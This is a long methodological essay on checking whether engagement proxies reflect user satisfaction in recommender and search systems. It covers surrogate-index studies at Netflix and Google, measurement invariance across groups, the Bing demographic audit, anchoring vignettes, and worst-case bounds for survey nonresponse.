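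Bibaut and colleagues measured the distortion at Netflix. They reduced each of 96 treatment-control comparisons to a sample of 15 million users, then to one million. The slope between effects on a short-term metric and effects on a long-term metric was about 50% steeper in the smaller samples, although the treatments were the same. Subtracting an estimate of the error covariance removed about 63% of the bias.

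An evaluator can also avoid the problem by randomly splitting each experiment's users in half, then measuring the effect on the proxy in one half and the effect on the outcome in the other. The errors in the two estimates then come from different people and are unrelated. An evaluator who uses neither remedy may choose a bad metric. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), also from Netflix, shows that a simple scoring method can rank a proxy that shares only noise with the outcome above one that shares real effects with it.

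### Netflix's 200 tests

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, checked whether early estimates would have led Netflix to the same decisions as later ones. They used 200 tests of personalization algorithms with 1,098 treatment groups. For each group, they predicted a metric's average over 63 days from its first 14 days. The early and late estimates led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

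This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day estimates weren't statistically significant. Answering "no significant effect" every time would have been right just as often. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5% of cases, and that 7.5-point difference would limit agreement to 92.5%.

The results for launches are more useful. For every 100 changes that Netflix would have launched after 63 days, it would have launched about 82 using the index. Of these, 65 (79%) would have been among the 100, and the other 17 would have had no significant effect at 63 days. None of the 82 would have had a significantly negative effect.

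Zhang and colleagues argue that two-week tests are worthwhile even though they miss a third of the good changes. A company could run up to four times as many experiments with them, and would need to run only about 53% more to find as many good changes as before. The argument is reasonable if the company has plenty of ideas to test.

The comparison was a fairly easy test of the index, though. The first 14 days make up 22% of the 63-day average, so chance differences in those days affect both estimates. The index also predicted a metric from earlier values of the same metric, an approach that workshop participants found hard to beat. The equivalent for satisfaction would be predicting later survey answers from earlier ones, which is quite different from predicting them from clicks.

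### Google's 307 tests

Tripuraneni and colleagues wanted to find the best proxy for a new test. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the long-term outcome, which works out as

quality = r / √(1 + noise/signal)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. Noise is the variance of the error in the measured effect on the proxy, and signal is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments.

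The best proxy depends on the size of the test. Suppose proxy A has an r of 0.8 and three times as much noise as signal, while proxy B has an r of 0.5 and a quarter as much noise as signal. B is slightly better, with a quality of 0.45 against 0.40. With ten times as many users, the noise falls to a tenth and A is better, with a quality of 0.70 against 0.49.

They tried this on 307 experiments with a recommender, using three proxies that experts considered relevant to long-term satisfaction. The agreement score in the table is the number of experiments that significantly moved the proxy and the long-term metric in the same direction, minus the number that significantly moved them in opposite directions, with the result rescaled.

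| Metric | Significant effects | Agreement score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination, adapted to test size | 18% | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Combination from an older method | 18% | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| First proxy alone | 6% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second proxy alone | 37% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Third proxy alone | 17% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The new combination did best on agreement and quality, but its quality of 0.30 is still low. Under the paper's assumptions, this implies that the proxy gives the correct sign of the long-term effect about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 60% figure includes many changes with almost no effect, for which a wrong sign matters little. Experts had picked the third proxy, yet it contained almost no information about the long-term metric, so expert selection does not guarantee a useful proxy.

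### Results from 2026

*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) considers outcomes that a company can observe during a test but only measure imprecisely. In 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment groups, about 60% of the groups had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% significantly affected plays, which matter more to the company. Chou calculated that decisions should give clicks all the weight when there are fewer than about two million users per group. Clicks should get 52% of the weight at the median size of five million and about 10% at 25 million, with plays getting the rest.

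In Chou's simulations, relying only on the proxy gets riskier as tests get larger. A change that has no effect on plays can still affect clicks, and a large enough test will detect even a tiny increase. In the model, half of such changes raise clicks, so a clicks-only rule mistakenly launches close to 50% of them in very large tests, instead of the intended 5%. Large platforms are therefore more likely than small ones to be misled by a proxy.

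*The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) found that removing shared noise can make it harder to pick a proxy. The study compared 69 candidate proxies in 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando, where the outcome was profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. Only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on profit came from real differences between the experiments.

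In Provenzano's illustration, proxy A's true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with the outcome's true effects, and proxy B's have a covariance of 0.8, so A is better. Shared noise adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's, so the observed figures are 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the noise gives the right values but narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.2, while the uncertainty from the limited number of experiments stays the same. A company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank the proxies as reliably with the corrected figures as with the uncorrected ones.

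In simulations based on Zalando's data, the uncorrected method ranked 81.7% of pairs of proxies correctly. The strongest correction lowered this to 64.3%. A mild correction that adjusted for noise in the proxy but kept the shared noise did best, at 85.4%.

The uncorrected method did well because, at Zalando, proxies that were closely related to profit among customers also tended to track it across experiments. The rank correlation between the strengths of these two relationships was 0.65. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulation, the method's accuracy fell to 60.2%. I would not rely on this result when the outcome is satisfaction, because with clickbait the relationship among users is opposite to the effects of treatments.

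Shared noise also remains a problem when a company judges the proxy it has picked. When Provenzano scored decisions on the same customers whose data had informed them, the apparent benefit of the uncorrected method was 0.562, compared with 0.249 on different customers.

### What retention leaves out

All these tests relied on eventually observing the true outcome for at least some people. The job training study had nine years of employment records, and Netflix had 63 days of usage. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a platform can't validate a surrogate without running at least some long experiments. Such experiments let a platform observe retention, but they don't help with sentiment, which the logs don't record however long the experiment runs.

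Platforms therefore tend to validate proxies on retention and hope that people who stay are satisfied. The workshop's standard problem was to use a week of engagement to predict the number of daily active users six months later. Meta judged its question about returning for more posts, described earlier, by whether people came back. A proxy validated this way will also count habitual visits as successes.

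Two strong-looking links can add up to a weak one. Suppose that, across experiments, effects on a proxy have a correlation of 0.9 with effects on retention, and effects on retention have a correlation of 0.4 with effects on satisfaction. The correlation between the proxy and satisfaction can then be anything in the range

0.9 × 0.4 ± √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.4²))

which runs from −0.04 to 0.76. The proxy may be useless for satisfaction even though it has passed a demanding test on retention. If retention and satisfaction had a correlation of 0.7, the range would be 0.32 to 0.94, but a platform that has never measured satisfaction doesn't know which case it is in.

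Retention tests can also miss people who stopped visiting because earlier recommendations were bad. Sigerson and colleagues note that short experiments include too many highly active users and may exclude anyone who doesn't visit during the test. If the people who left come mostly from one group, testing a proxy on the remaining users will show little about how well it works for that group.

#### Using survey answers as the outcome

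To validate a proxy for satisfaction, a platform has to collect some data on satisfaction. It could survey a random sample of users in each of its regular experiments and treat each experiment's effect on their answers as the outcome. If it measures the proxy on other users in the same experiment, the two estimates won't share noise.

This requires many answers because most changes to a ranker have small effects. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied, and the true effects of new rankers have a standard deviation of half a percentage point. With 2,000 answers in each group, real differences make up only about 9% of the variation in measured effects, which is about as low as the share for profit at Zalando. With 20,000 answers in each group, the share is about half.

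A large platform could do this across a hundred experiments, but a small job board could not. If new rankers also change who responds, the platform might choose a proxy that predicts willingness to answer surveys.

### A similarity score checked against ratings

Many simulations of recommender systems use a proxy for users' benefit without comparing it with anything users have reported. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison, and its proxy did poorly.

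Researchers have studied a possible future in which each person has an AI agent that collects suggestions from competing platforms and chooses among them. Platforms can exaggerate how well their items fit the request, so the agent discounts each platform's claims based on how much that platform has exaggerated before. The researchers ask whether people would be better off using such an agent than staying with one platform.

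For one test, the researchers divided 2,048 musical products from Amazon among 32 imaginary platforms. They used a language model to turn product descriptions into lists of numbers, and built each user's profile by averaging the lists for products the user had liked. In the simulation, a product's value to a user was its similarity to a request based on that user's profile. The researchers state that this value is a proxy, not observed satisfaction.

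An appendix compares products' similarity to users' profiles with the users' real ratings. Across 130 ratings from 58 users, the rank correlation was 0.101 (95% interval −0.117 to 0.265). In a second sample, with 119 ratings from 92 users, it was −0.185 (−0.349 to −0.006). If anything, users in the second sample gave lower ratings to products that more closely resembled what they had liked before.

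The check gives no support for treating a higher similarity score as a sign of a happier customer, but it doesn't prove that similarity is worthless. The samples are small, and the researchers had to use general profiles because they didn't know what people were looking for when they bought each product. People also mostly rate things they have chosen, so the ratings can't show whether similarity helps to rule out products they would never consider.

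Zheng and colleagues then repeated the simulation with a different proxy, a model that predicts ratings from past ratings. The table shows the results when platforms learn from experience how much to exaggerate.

| Change in average value to users | Similarity | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that discounts exaggeration, compared with one that doesn't | +0.007 | +0.002 |
| Agent that discounts exaggeration, compared with staying on one platform | −0.008 | +0.009 |

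Discounting exaggeration helped with either proxy, but the main question was whether people were better off than on their original platform, and the answer depended on the proxy. One proxy showed a loss of 0.008, with an interval that just includes zero, and the other showed a gain of 0.009, with an interval that excludes zero. The second proxy isn't clearly better, since its predictions were slightly less accurate than those of a simple model that uses only the average tendencies of users and products.

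Repeating an analysis with a second proxy takes little work and shows which conclusions depend on the choice of proxy. It can't detect a flaw that both proxies share, so finding one requires reports from users. About 1,500 independent ratings would be enough to estimate a correlation like the one in the appendix to within 0.05.

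## Checking that a measure means the same for every group

A proxy that tracks satisfaction well across all users can still give wrong comparisons between groups. Suppose a measure overstates satisfaction by 20 points for one group, which makes up a tenth of users, and is accurate for everyone else. The platform's average is off by only 2 points, but the gap between that group and other users is off by 20. If the measure overstated everyone's satisfaction by 20 points, the average would be off by 20 but the gap would be correct.

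*Measurement invariance* is the condition that people with the same true level of a construct get the same expected score whatever their group. With X for the score, S for the true level and g for the group,

E[X | S = s, g] = E[X | S = s]

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a stricter definition from Meredith (1993), which requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same across groups at each true level. Equal expected scores are enough for comparing averages. They point out that if Meredith's condition fails, either the measure is flawed or the construct differs between the groups. The condition fails, for example, for the hypothetical users who pressed Twitter's "See less often" button half as often as others.

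### Two ways of using a five-point scale

Surveys can fail in the same way if groups have different habits of answering. In this made-up example, group 1 is more sparing with praise:

| How the user feels about a recommendation | Group 0's answer | Group 1's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Terrible | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | 2 | 2 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 3 |
| Good | 4 | 3 |
| Wonderful | 5 | 4 |

If both groups get equal numbers of all five kinds, group 0's average answer is 3.0 and group 1's is 2.6, a false gap of 0.4 points. Counting answers of 4 or 5 as "satisfied" makes the gap look worse, at 40% for group 0 and 20% for group 1.

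Now suppose the platform improves group 1's recommendations until all the poor ones are wonderful. Group 1's average rises to 3.0, and the survey shows no gap between the groups. If group 1 used the scale as group 0 does, its average would be 3.6, so group 0 is now worse served by 0.6 points.

Other people favor the ends of a scale. A group that answers 1 for poor and 5 for good will seem more satisfied than others with a service that is mostly good, and less satisfied with one that is mostly poor.

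Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, found that groups use a 0-to-4 harm scale differently. In one dataset, people of different ethnicities, ages and genders rated AI-generated images, while experts following guidelines marked each image safe or unsafe. East Asian and Latino raters distinguished safe images from unsafe ones about as well as others did, but their higher scores predicted an unsafe label from the experts less reliably than other groups' did. As East Asian raters' scores rose from 1 to 3, the share of images that experts had marked unsafe didn't consistently increase. Averaging the scores would still count each step as one more unit of harm.

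When Mishra and colleagues used the other raters' ratings as the standard instead of the experts', Black raters diverged from it most. A group can therefore seem to misuse a scale because the standard reflects someone else's view of harm. The same could happen with satisfaction, for which there are no expert guidelines.

### Tests with several questions

Psychologists usually test for invariance by assuming that each answer depends on the true level in a straight line:

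X = a + b · S + error

The intercept a is the expected answer when S is zero, and the loading b is how much the answer rises with S. If S₁ and S₀ are the groups' average levels, then

gap in answers = (a₁ − a₀) + b₁S₁ − b₀S₀

When the groups share both a and b, this reduces to b(S₁ − S₀), which is proportional to the true gap. Equal loadings (b) are called *metric invariance*, and equal loadings and intercepts (a) are called *scalar invariance*. *Working Adults' Intentions to Participate in Microlearning* explains that without scalar invariance, a group's norm of rating higher or lower can create a difference in averages. With metric invariance alone, an evaluator can still compare how much a new ranker changed each group's satisfaction, provided each group's answering habits stay the same, because subtracting the "before" score from the "after" score cancels the intercept.

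Researchers first fit the model with separate values for each group, then force the values to be equal and see how much worse it fits. By a common rule, a drop of up to 0.01 is acceptable in a fit index where 1 is perfect. *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) tested a questionnaire across gender, field of study and whether students were the first in their family at university, and the index never fell by more than 0.002. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (2026) compared English and Chinese versions of a questionnaire and found drops of 0.003 and 0.007, which are also acceptable, although a different measure of fit was slightly outside its recommended range from the start.

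The tests need several questions about the same construct. With only one, as in most pop-up surveys, an evaluator can't tell whether groups differ in a or in S. Even then, the tests detect only questions that behave differently from the rest. If people in one group add half a point to every answer out of politeness, the model counts the half point as greater satisfaction and the questionnaire passes.

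Invariance tests seem to be rare in research on recommenders. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, writes that user fairness typically means equal recommendation effectiveness, which is meant to ensure that users are equally satisfied. An invariance test would check whether equal effectiveness scores mean equal satisfaction.

Checking for invariance is also new in the evaluation of language models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody has systematically tested benchmarks for invariance across languages. The usual test compares groups of equal ability, but equal ability is hard to define when the language itself affects how well models perform.

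Language models that answer surveys in place of users may also use the response scale differently from people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. This tendency shifted their answers by up to 1.5 scale points compared with people's.

### An audit of Bing

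Most platforms judge satisfaction by behavior, which may also mean different things in different groups, but they have no answers from users to check. In *Auditing Search Engines for Differential Satisfaction Across Demographics*, Mehrotra, Sharma and colleagues (2017) tried to separate satisfaction from habit among users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Like a recommender, a search engine picks a few items from a large stock and learns from what people click.

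The researchers used two weeks of American desktop and laptop searches from February 2016, with 32 million views of a results page by 4 million users. They took ages and genders from users' accounts and dropped anyone whose search history suggested a different age or gender. This removes false registrations, but also people who search unlike others of their age, so it may exaggerate the differences between groups.

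| Metric | What it measures | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Graded utility | A model's four-level estimate of satisfaction, from the search's outcome and the user's effort | Higher |
| Reformulation rate | Share of queries that the user followed with a reworded one | Lower |
| Page click count | Clicks on the results page | Higher |
| Successful click count | Clicked results on which the user stayed more than 30 seconds | Higher |

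Older users did better on all four metrics. For successful clicks, the youngest group scored 0 and the oldest 0.31. These scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they show a clear ordering but not how many clicks separated the groups. Men and women scored about the same.

The age difference could have come from the kinds of searches each group made. About 30% of older users' queries were navigational (searches for a particular site), compared with 13% of younger users'. Younger users also made more rare queries, which search engines tend to handle worse.

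The difference could also have come from the 30-second threshold. Suppose everyone gives up on a useless page after 100 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute leaves after 24 seconds, so the click counts as a failure. Someone who reads 180 words a minute leaves after 33 seconds, so the click counts as a success. If 60% of pages are useful and everyone stays on those for more than 30 seconds, the metric records 60% success for the faster readers and 100% for the slower ones.

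#### Matching searches

Mehrotra and colleagues first compared people in nearly identical situations. They kept only navigational queries that every group had made at least ten times. For each query, they assumed people wanted the result that the most users had successfully clicked to end their search. They then dropped every search that ended differently or showed a different set of top results. This left 1.2 million page views, less than 4% of the total.

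The age differences became much smaller, and there was still no gender difference. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that the raw trend probably didn't reflect real satisfaction, since a failure to serve younger users should also have appeared in the matched data.

That conclusion is stronger than the method allows, because the matching keeps only searches that ended in success. If one group finds what it wants 90% of the time and another 60%, dropping the failures leaves both groups with a 100% success rate. The filter also relies on the 30-second threshold that was in doubt. The matched data do show that people of different ages behave similarly when they look for the same well-known site and find it.

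#### Modeling difficulty

A *multilevel model* let the researchers include failed searches and rare queries. It predicts each metric from the difficulty of the query:

expected metric = intercept + slope × difficulty

For counts and rates, the model applies this line to a transformed version of the metric. Each combination of age, gender and topic has its own intercept and slope, which the model builds from separate effects for each of the three. It pulls effects supported by little data toward zero, so that a few unusual searches by teenagers about gardening don't produce an extreme estimate.

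The researchers measured each query's difficulty by ranking the queries within each group on graded utility, then averaging each query's rank across groups. This was sensible because a habit that raises all of a group's scores equally doesn't change how its queries rank.

In a sample of 1.4 million page views, gender again had little effect. Older users scored slightly higher on graded utility and both click counts, and the difference in successful clicks was larger on difficult queries. The model adjusts for what people searched for, but its age effect still combines differences in satisfaction, reading speed, clicking habits and what people meant by the same query.

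#### Comparing pairs

The last method drops the attempt to measure each group's satisfaction and estimates the difference directly. The researchers drew 2.7 billion pairs of page views, each pair for the same query, and asked which user was more satisfied. (They report about 62,000 queries with 10,000 pairs each, which would make 620 million, so they may have sampled each combination of groups separately.)

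If only one of the two users reworded the query, the other counted as more satisfied. Otherwise, the users' metrics had to differ by a wide margin for either to count as more satisfied, such as 0.4 on graded utility, which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers set these margins at 2.5 times the largest effect of age or gender in the multilevel model, so that habit alone couldn't decide the comparison.

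The older user was slightly more likely to be ahead, but the probabilities for all pairs of age groups were close to 0.5. A probability of 0.52, for example, would mean that the user from one group was ahead in 52 of every 100 decided pairs.

A wide margin reduces a bias without removing it. The margin of 0.4 implies that habits add at most 0.16 to one group's graded utility. Suppose they add 0.16 for older users, and an older and a younger user really differ by 0.3. The recorded difference is 0.46 if the older user is more satisfied, so the pair counts, but only 0.14 if the younger user is, so the pair is ignored. The rule about rewording has no margin, and people who type quickly may reword a query more readily.

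#### The rival engine

Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the comparison of pairs on a leading competitor's engine, using a week of data that the analytics company comScore collected from volunteers in November 2011. Older users again came out slightly ahead. The two companies had developed their engines independently, so a flaw in one company's ranking was unlikely to explain both results. The researchers therefore suspected that the trend came from unmodeled differences between the groups, and called for metrics that don't depend on demographics.

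This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out that both engines served younger people worse because both struggle with the questions younger people ask. Reading speed also can't explain the rival's result, since the comScore data contained only page clicks, not reading times. The laboratory studies of reading speed that the paper cites found little difference between age groups in ordinary reading, but some when relevant and irrelevant text were mixed, as they often are on the web.

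The finding about gender is the most secure because it held in every analysis. It could still be wrong if men and women have different habits that happen to cancel out a difference in satisfaction.

### When dissatisfied users leave

All these comparisons cover only people who were still using the platform. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join a platform that satisfies 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1. If 80% of the dissatisfied people in each group leave, satisfaction among those who remain is 95% in group 0 and 83% in group 1, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 12. If instead half of the dissatisfied people in group 0 leave and 90% of those in group 1 do, perhaps because group 1 has better alternatives, the figures are 89% and 91%, and the group the platform serves worse appears more satisfied.

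People can also keep using a search engine but stop bringing it their harder tasks. Suppose group 0 is satisfied with 95% of easy searches and 50% of hard ones, and makes equal numbers of both. Group 1 is satisfied with 90% of easy searches and 20% of hard ones, so it has nearly given up on hard searches and 95% of its searches are easy. Overall satisfaction is 72.5% in group 0 and 86.5% in group 1, although group 1 gets worse results for both kinds. Older Bing users' many navigational queries might be due to habit or to giving up on harder searches, and the logs don't show which. Matching queries across groups would correct the comparison for searches people still make, but not for those they no longer attempt.

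Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, found the opposite age trend in music and film recommenders. They hid a fifth of each person's history and scored how highly the system ranked the hidden items. Scores fell steadily with age, and how much a person had used the service was the strongest predictor of their score. Among music listeners aged 34 and over, 24% were in the lowest of seven usage levels and 9% were in the highest. Among those aged 18 and under, 11% were in the lowest level and 17% were in the highest.

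Light use gives the system less to learn from, which would make its recommendations worse. Neophytou and colleagues note that poor recommendations may also lead to light use. If so, an evaluator who adjusted for usage might hide the harm they were looking for. The study also excluded the roughly 10% of listeners with 40 or fewer artists, because the system had too little data on them. Such exclusions are common and may remove many of the people the service has already served poorly.

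A better comparison starts with everyone who joined in a given month and keeps those who leave in the denominator. The evaluator then has to survey people who no longer open the app and ask current users what they have started doing elsewhere.

### When a proxy stands for different things

Jacobs and Wallach discuss an algorithm that predicted patients' health costs to choose who would enter an extra-care program. It failed even though its predictions were accurate. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. But Black patients had less access to care, so equal costs did not mean equal need.

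According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for enrollment, and flagged others at or above the 55th percentile for possible enrollment with input from their doctors. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that among patients classed as very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with similar scores.

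Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019) calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained a new version of the algorithm on patients' health data. The original had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients, and PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the new version cut this by 84%, to fewer than 8,000.

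A recommender can have the same fault if a click or application represents less benefit for one group than for another. Comparing predicted clicks with actual clicks in each group won't reveal it, just as comparing predicted costs with actual costs didn't. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they also had a record of patients' illnesses, but a platform has no such record of satisfaction until it asks its users.

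### Asking people to rate someone else

*Anchoring vignettes* are short descriptions of imaginary people, whom respondents rate on the same scale they use to rate themselves. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) introduced them to deal with cases like one described by the economist Amartya Sen. People in Kerala live the longest of any Indian state and report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where lives are short and medical care is poor, report among the least.

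A job board could write a vignette about Ana, who wants part-time office work near home and gets ten recommendations, three of which fit. Suppose two users both rate their own recommendations 3 out of 5, but one rates Ana's 2 and the other rates them 4. The first user thinks their own recommendations are better than Ana's and the second thinks theirs are worse, so their 3s mean different things. With four vignettes, an evaluator can place each user at one of nine levels, either matching a vignette or falling above, below or between them.

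King and colleagues assume that people apply the same standards to themselves as to the characters (*response consistency*) and that everyone understands each character's situation in the same way (*vignette equivalence*). Someone who sympathizes with Ana but blames themselves for their own bad matches would violate response consistency.

The correction can reverse a result. Thune, Falk Erhag and colleagues (2026), in *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, surveyed Swedes aged 60 to 85. Women rated their health 0.27 higher, on the scale of a statistical model, than men with similar illnesses and symptoms. After a correction that modeled how each group used the answer options, women's ratings were 0.25 lower than men's. A simpler correction, like the one in the job board example, showed no difference between men and women. That correction could use only the 55% of people who had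 ranked all four vignettes in the intended order, and women were less likely than men to have done so.

The study is good evidence that the raw comparison was unreliable, but weaker evidence about which sex was healthier. Thune and colleagues suggest that unadjusted ratings may be enough for prediction, but that comparisons between groups need the adjustment.

Vignettes work less well across countries. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* found that both assumptions failed in comparisons between eight countries in Africa and Asia, although vignette equivalence held within some of them. Vignettes also make surveys longer and more tiring, according to Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), who tested pictures as an alternative in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*. A platform that gets one tap from a busy user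 can't add four vignettes. It could give them to a separate sample from each group and use the results to correct the short survey, if answering habits are similar in the sample and the survey.

### Checking the measure in each group

Vignettes can correct survey answers but not reading times. For behavioral measures, an evaluator needs a *validation sample*, a random set of users from each group who also say how satisfied they were. Here are some invented results for a search engine:

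| | Younger users | Older users |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with a click of over 30 seconds | 60% | 70% |
| Satisfied, after a search with such a click | 90% | 75% |
| Satisfied, after any other search | 30% | 20% |
| Satisfied overall | 66% | 58.5% |

The click metric puts older users 10 points ahead, when they are really 7.5 points behind. A measure is *calibrated by group* if the same score goes with the same average outcome in every group:

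E[S | X = x, g] = E[S | X = x]

The click metric doesn't mean the same thing for every group, but the evaluator can still get the right answer by converting each group's clicks with that group's own rates, as in the table.

Measurement invariance compares users with the same true level across groups, while calibration by group compares users with the same score. When groups differ in their true levels, a noisy measure usually can't satisfy both conditions. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of satisfied users and 80% of dissatisfied users in each of two groups, which meets the condition for invariance. If 80% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 are satisfied, the label "satisfied" is right 94% of the time in group 0 but 80% in group 1, so the model isn't calibrated by group.

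It labels 68% of group 0 and 50% of group 1 as satisfied, a gap of 18 points when the true gap is 30. Converting the labels with one set of rates for everyone shrinks the gap further, to 10 points. Converting them with each group's own rates gives the correct 30.

The main difficulty is the number of answers needed. Estimating a percentage to within 3 points can take about 1,000 answers, and the table needs two such percentages for each group. Dividing users by four age bands and two genders creates eight groups, which would require up to 16,000 answers, and small groups might not have enough members. A smaller sample can be enough for choosing between proxies. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to compare total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as outcomes.

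The validation answers also need checking, since groups may differ in how they use the scale and in which of their members respond. If the answers are biased, calibrating clicks against them transfers that bias to the calibrated clicks.

### Limits on using group data

Each of these checks requires knowing which group each user belongs to. European data protection law restricts the processing of data about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, and many users prefer not to share it. In the music data that Neophytou and colleagues used, 20% of listeners gave no age and 9% gave no gender.

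A platform can try to infer the missing group information, but this intrudes on people who chose to withhold it, and mistakes shrink the measured gap between groups. If two groups are the same size and the platform puts 20% of each in the wrong group, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. Dropping everyone whose group is uncertain, as the Bing audit did, avoids some of these mistakes but makes the sample less representative.

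When an audit converts clicks into satisfaction separately for older and younger users, the correction changes the audit report but not the recommendations users see. Using the same conversion to rank jobs would treat two people with identical behavior differently because of their age, which could count as disparate treatment. A platform can keep the correction out of its rankings by giving group data only to the audit team. It can also protect members of small minorities by publishing results only for groups large enough to hide individuals, but then nobody outside the audit team learns how well the platform serves those minorities.

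## Setting bounds on what stays unmeasured and reporting them

An evaluator without a trustworthy measure of satisfaction can still calculate the lowest and highest values it could take. In an earlier example, a platform surveyed 10,000 users, and 180 of the 250 who answered (72%) were satisfied. The true rate is 1.8% if none of the 9,750 users who did not answer were satisfied, and 99.3% if all of them were. Without further assumptions, the survey shows only that the rate lies within this range.

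With r for the response rate and μᵣ for the share of respondents who are satisfied, these *worst-case bounds* are

rμᵣ ≤ true satisfaction ≤ rμᵣ + (1 − r)

The economist Charles Manski began the formal study of such bounds in 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) treats them as a case of *partial identification*, in which data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range rather than a single value. The range is as wide as the share of people who stayed silent, which here is 97.5 percentage points.

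Assuming a limit on how much silent users differ from respondents can narrow the range. If satisfaction among silent users is within d of satisfaction among respondents, the true rate lies within d(1 − r) of μᵣ. With d at ten points, the range shrinks to between 62% and 82%. But the true rate in that example was 60%, which falls outside the narrower range because silent users were about 12 points less satisfied than respondents, slightly more than the assumption allowed. This trade-off is an example of Manski's *law of decreasing credibility*, which holds that a conclusion becomes less credible as the assumptions behind it get stronger.

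### Where to spend effort

The table compares three surveys, leaving out sampling error. In the last one, the platform picks 500 people at random, then sends them reminders and offers them payment until 70% have answered.

| Survey | Response rate | Satisfied respondents | Range, no assumption | Range, silent users within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up shown to 10,000 users | 2.5% | 72% | 1.8% to 99.3% | 62% to 82% |
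| Pop-up shown to 10 million users | 2.5% | 72% | 1.8% to 99.3% | 62% to 82% |
| 500 users, pursued | 70% | 60% | 42% to 72% | 57% to 63% |

The 350 answers from the small survey are more informative than 250,000 answers from the pop-up, even though their sampling error is about 5 points. A platform should therefore spend its money on persuading a small random sample to answer, and enlarge the sample only once nonresponse is no longer the main source of uncertainty.

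Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, combine the two kinds of error in one figure. With N respondents and no assumption about silent people, the best estimate is the middle of the range, and its typical error in the worst case is

½ √( r²/N + (1 − r)² )

They apply this to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024, in which callers tried to reach more than 113,000 voters and 1,532 responded. Among respondents who chose between the two main candidates, 54.4% preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. With no assumption about nonrespondents, the estimate is 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. Under the fairly mild assumption that Trump's support was zero to ten points lower among nonrespondents than among respondents, the estimate is 49.5%, give or take 5.1 points, which no longer shows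 a clear lead. The conventional margin is a 95% margin for sampling error alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two.

Weighting the answers by age or education doesn't narrow the worst-case range, because the people in each category who didn't answer could still hold any opinion. Background data help only if the evaluator knows something about these people that varies between categories.

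### Bounds on a gap

In a comparison of two groups, the uncertainty about each group adds to the uncertainty about the gap between them. Suppose a job board pays a random sample of older and younger users to say whether its recommendations left them encouraged or discouraged about their job search. In each group, 70% answer. Among respondents, 52% of older users and 58% of younger users feel encouraged, a gap of 6 points.

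If we assume nothing about silent users, older users could be from 34 points behind to 26 points ahead. If silent users in each group are within ten points of that group's respondents, older users are between 12 points behind and level. With a pop-up that only 2.5% of users answered, the range under the same assumption would be from about 26 points behind to 14 ahead.

It can be more useful to ask how much silent users would have to differ from respondents to erase the gap. In the paid survey, they would have to differ by 10 points in each group, in opposite directions. For the pop-up, about 3 points would be enough. If silent users in both groups were less encouraged than respondents by the same amount, the errors would cancel, because the response rates are equal.

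### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Long before Manski, the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey proposed this kind of worst-case calculation in 1954 for surveys like Alfred Kinsey's study of sexual behavior. By 1977, Cochran considered the resulting values too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) makes a similar criticism of worst-case bounds on treatment effects, which often include zero. A range from 1.8% to 99.3% is little help to a product team choosing between two rankers.

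Manski argues that the uncertainty comes from the data and that reporting a single number only hides it. This is right, but a team still has to make a decision. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each shrinks the range. Readers who reject the last assumption can then use the previous range instead of discarding the whole analysis.

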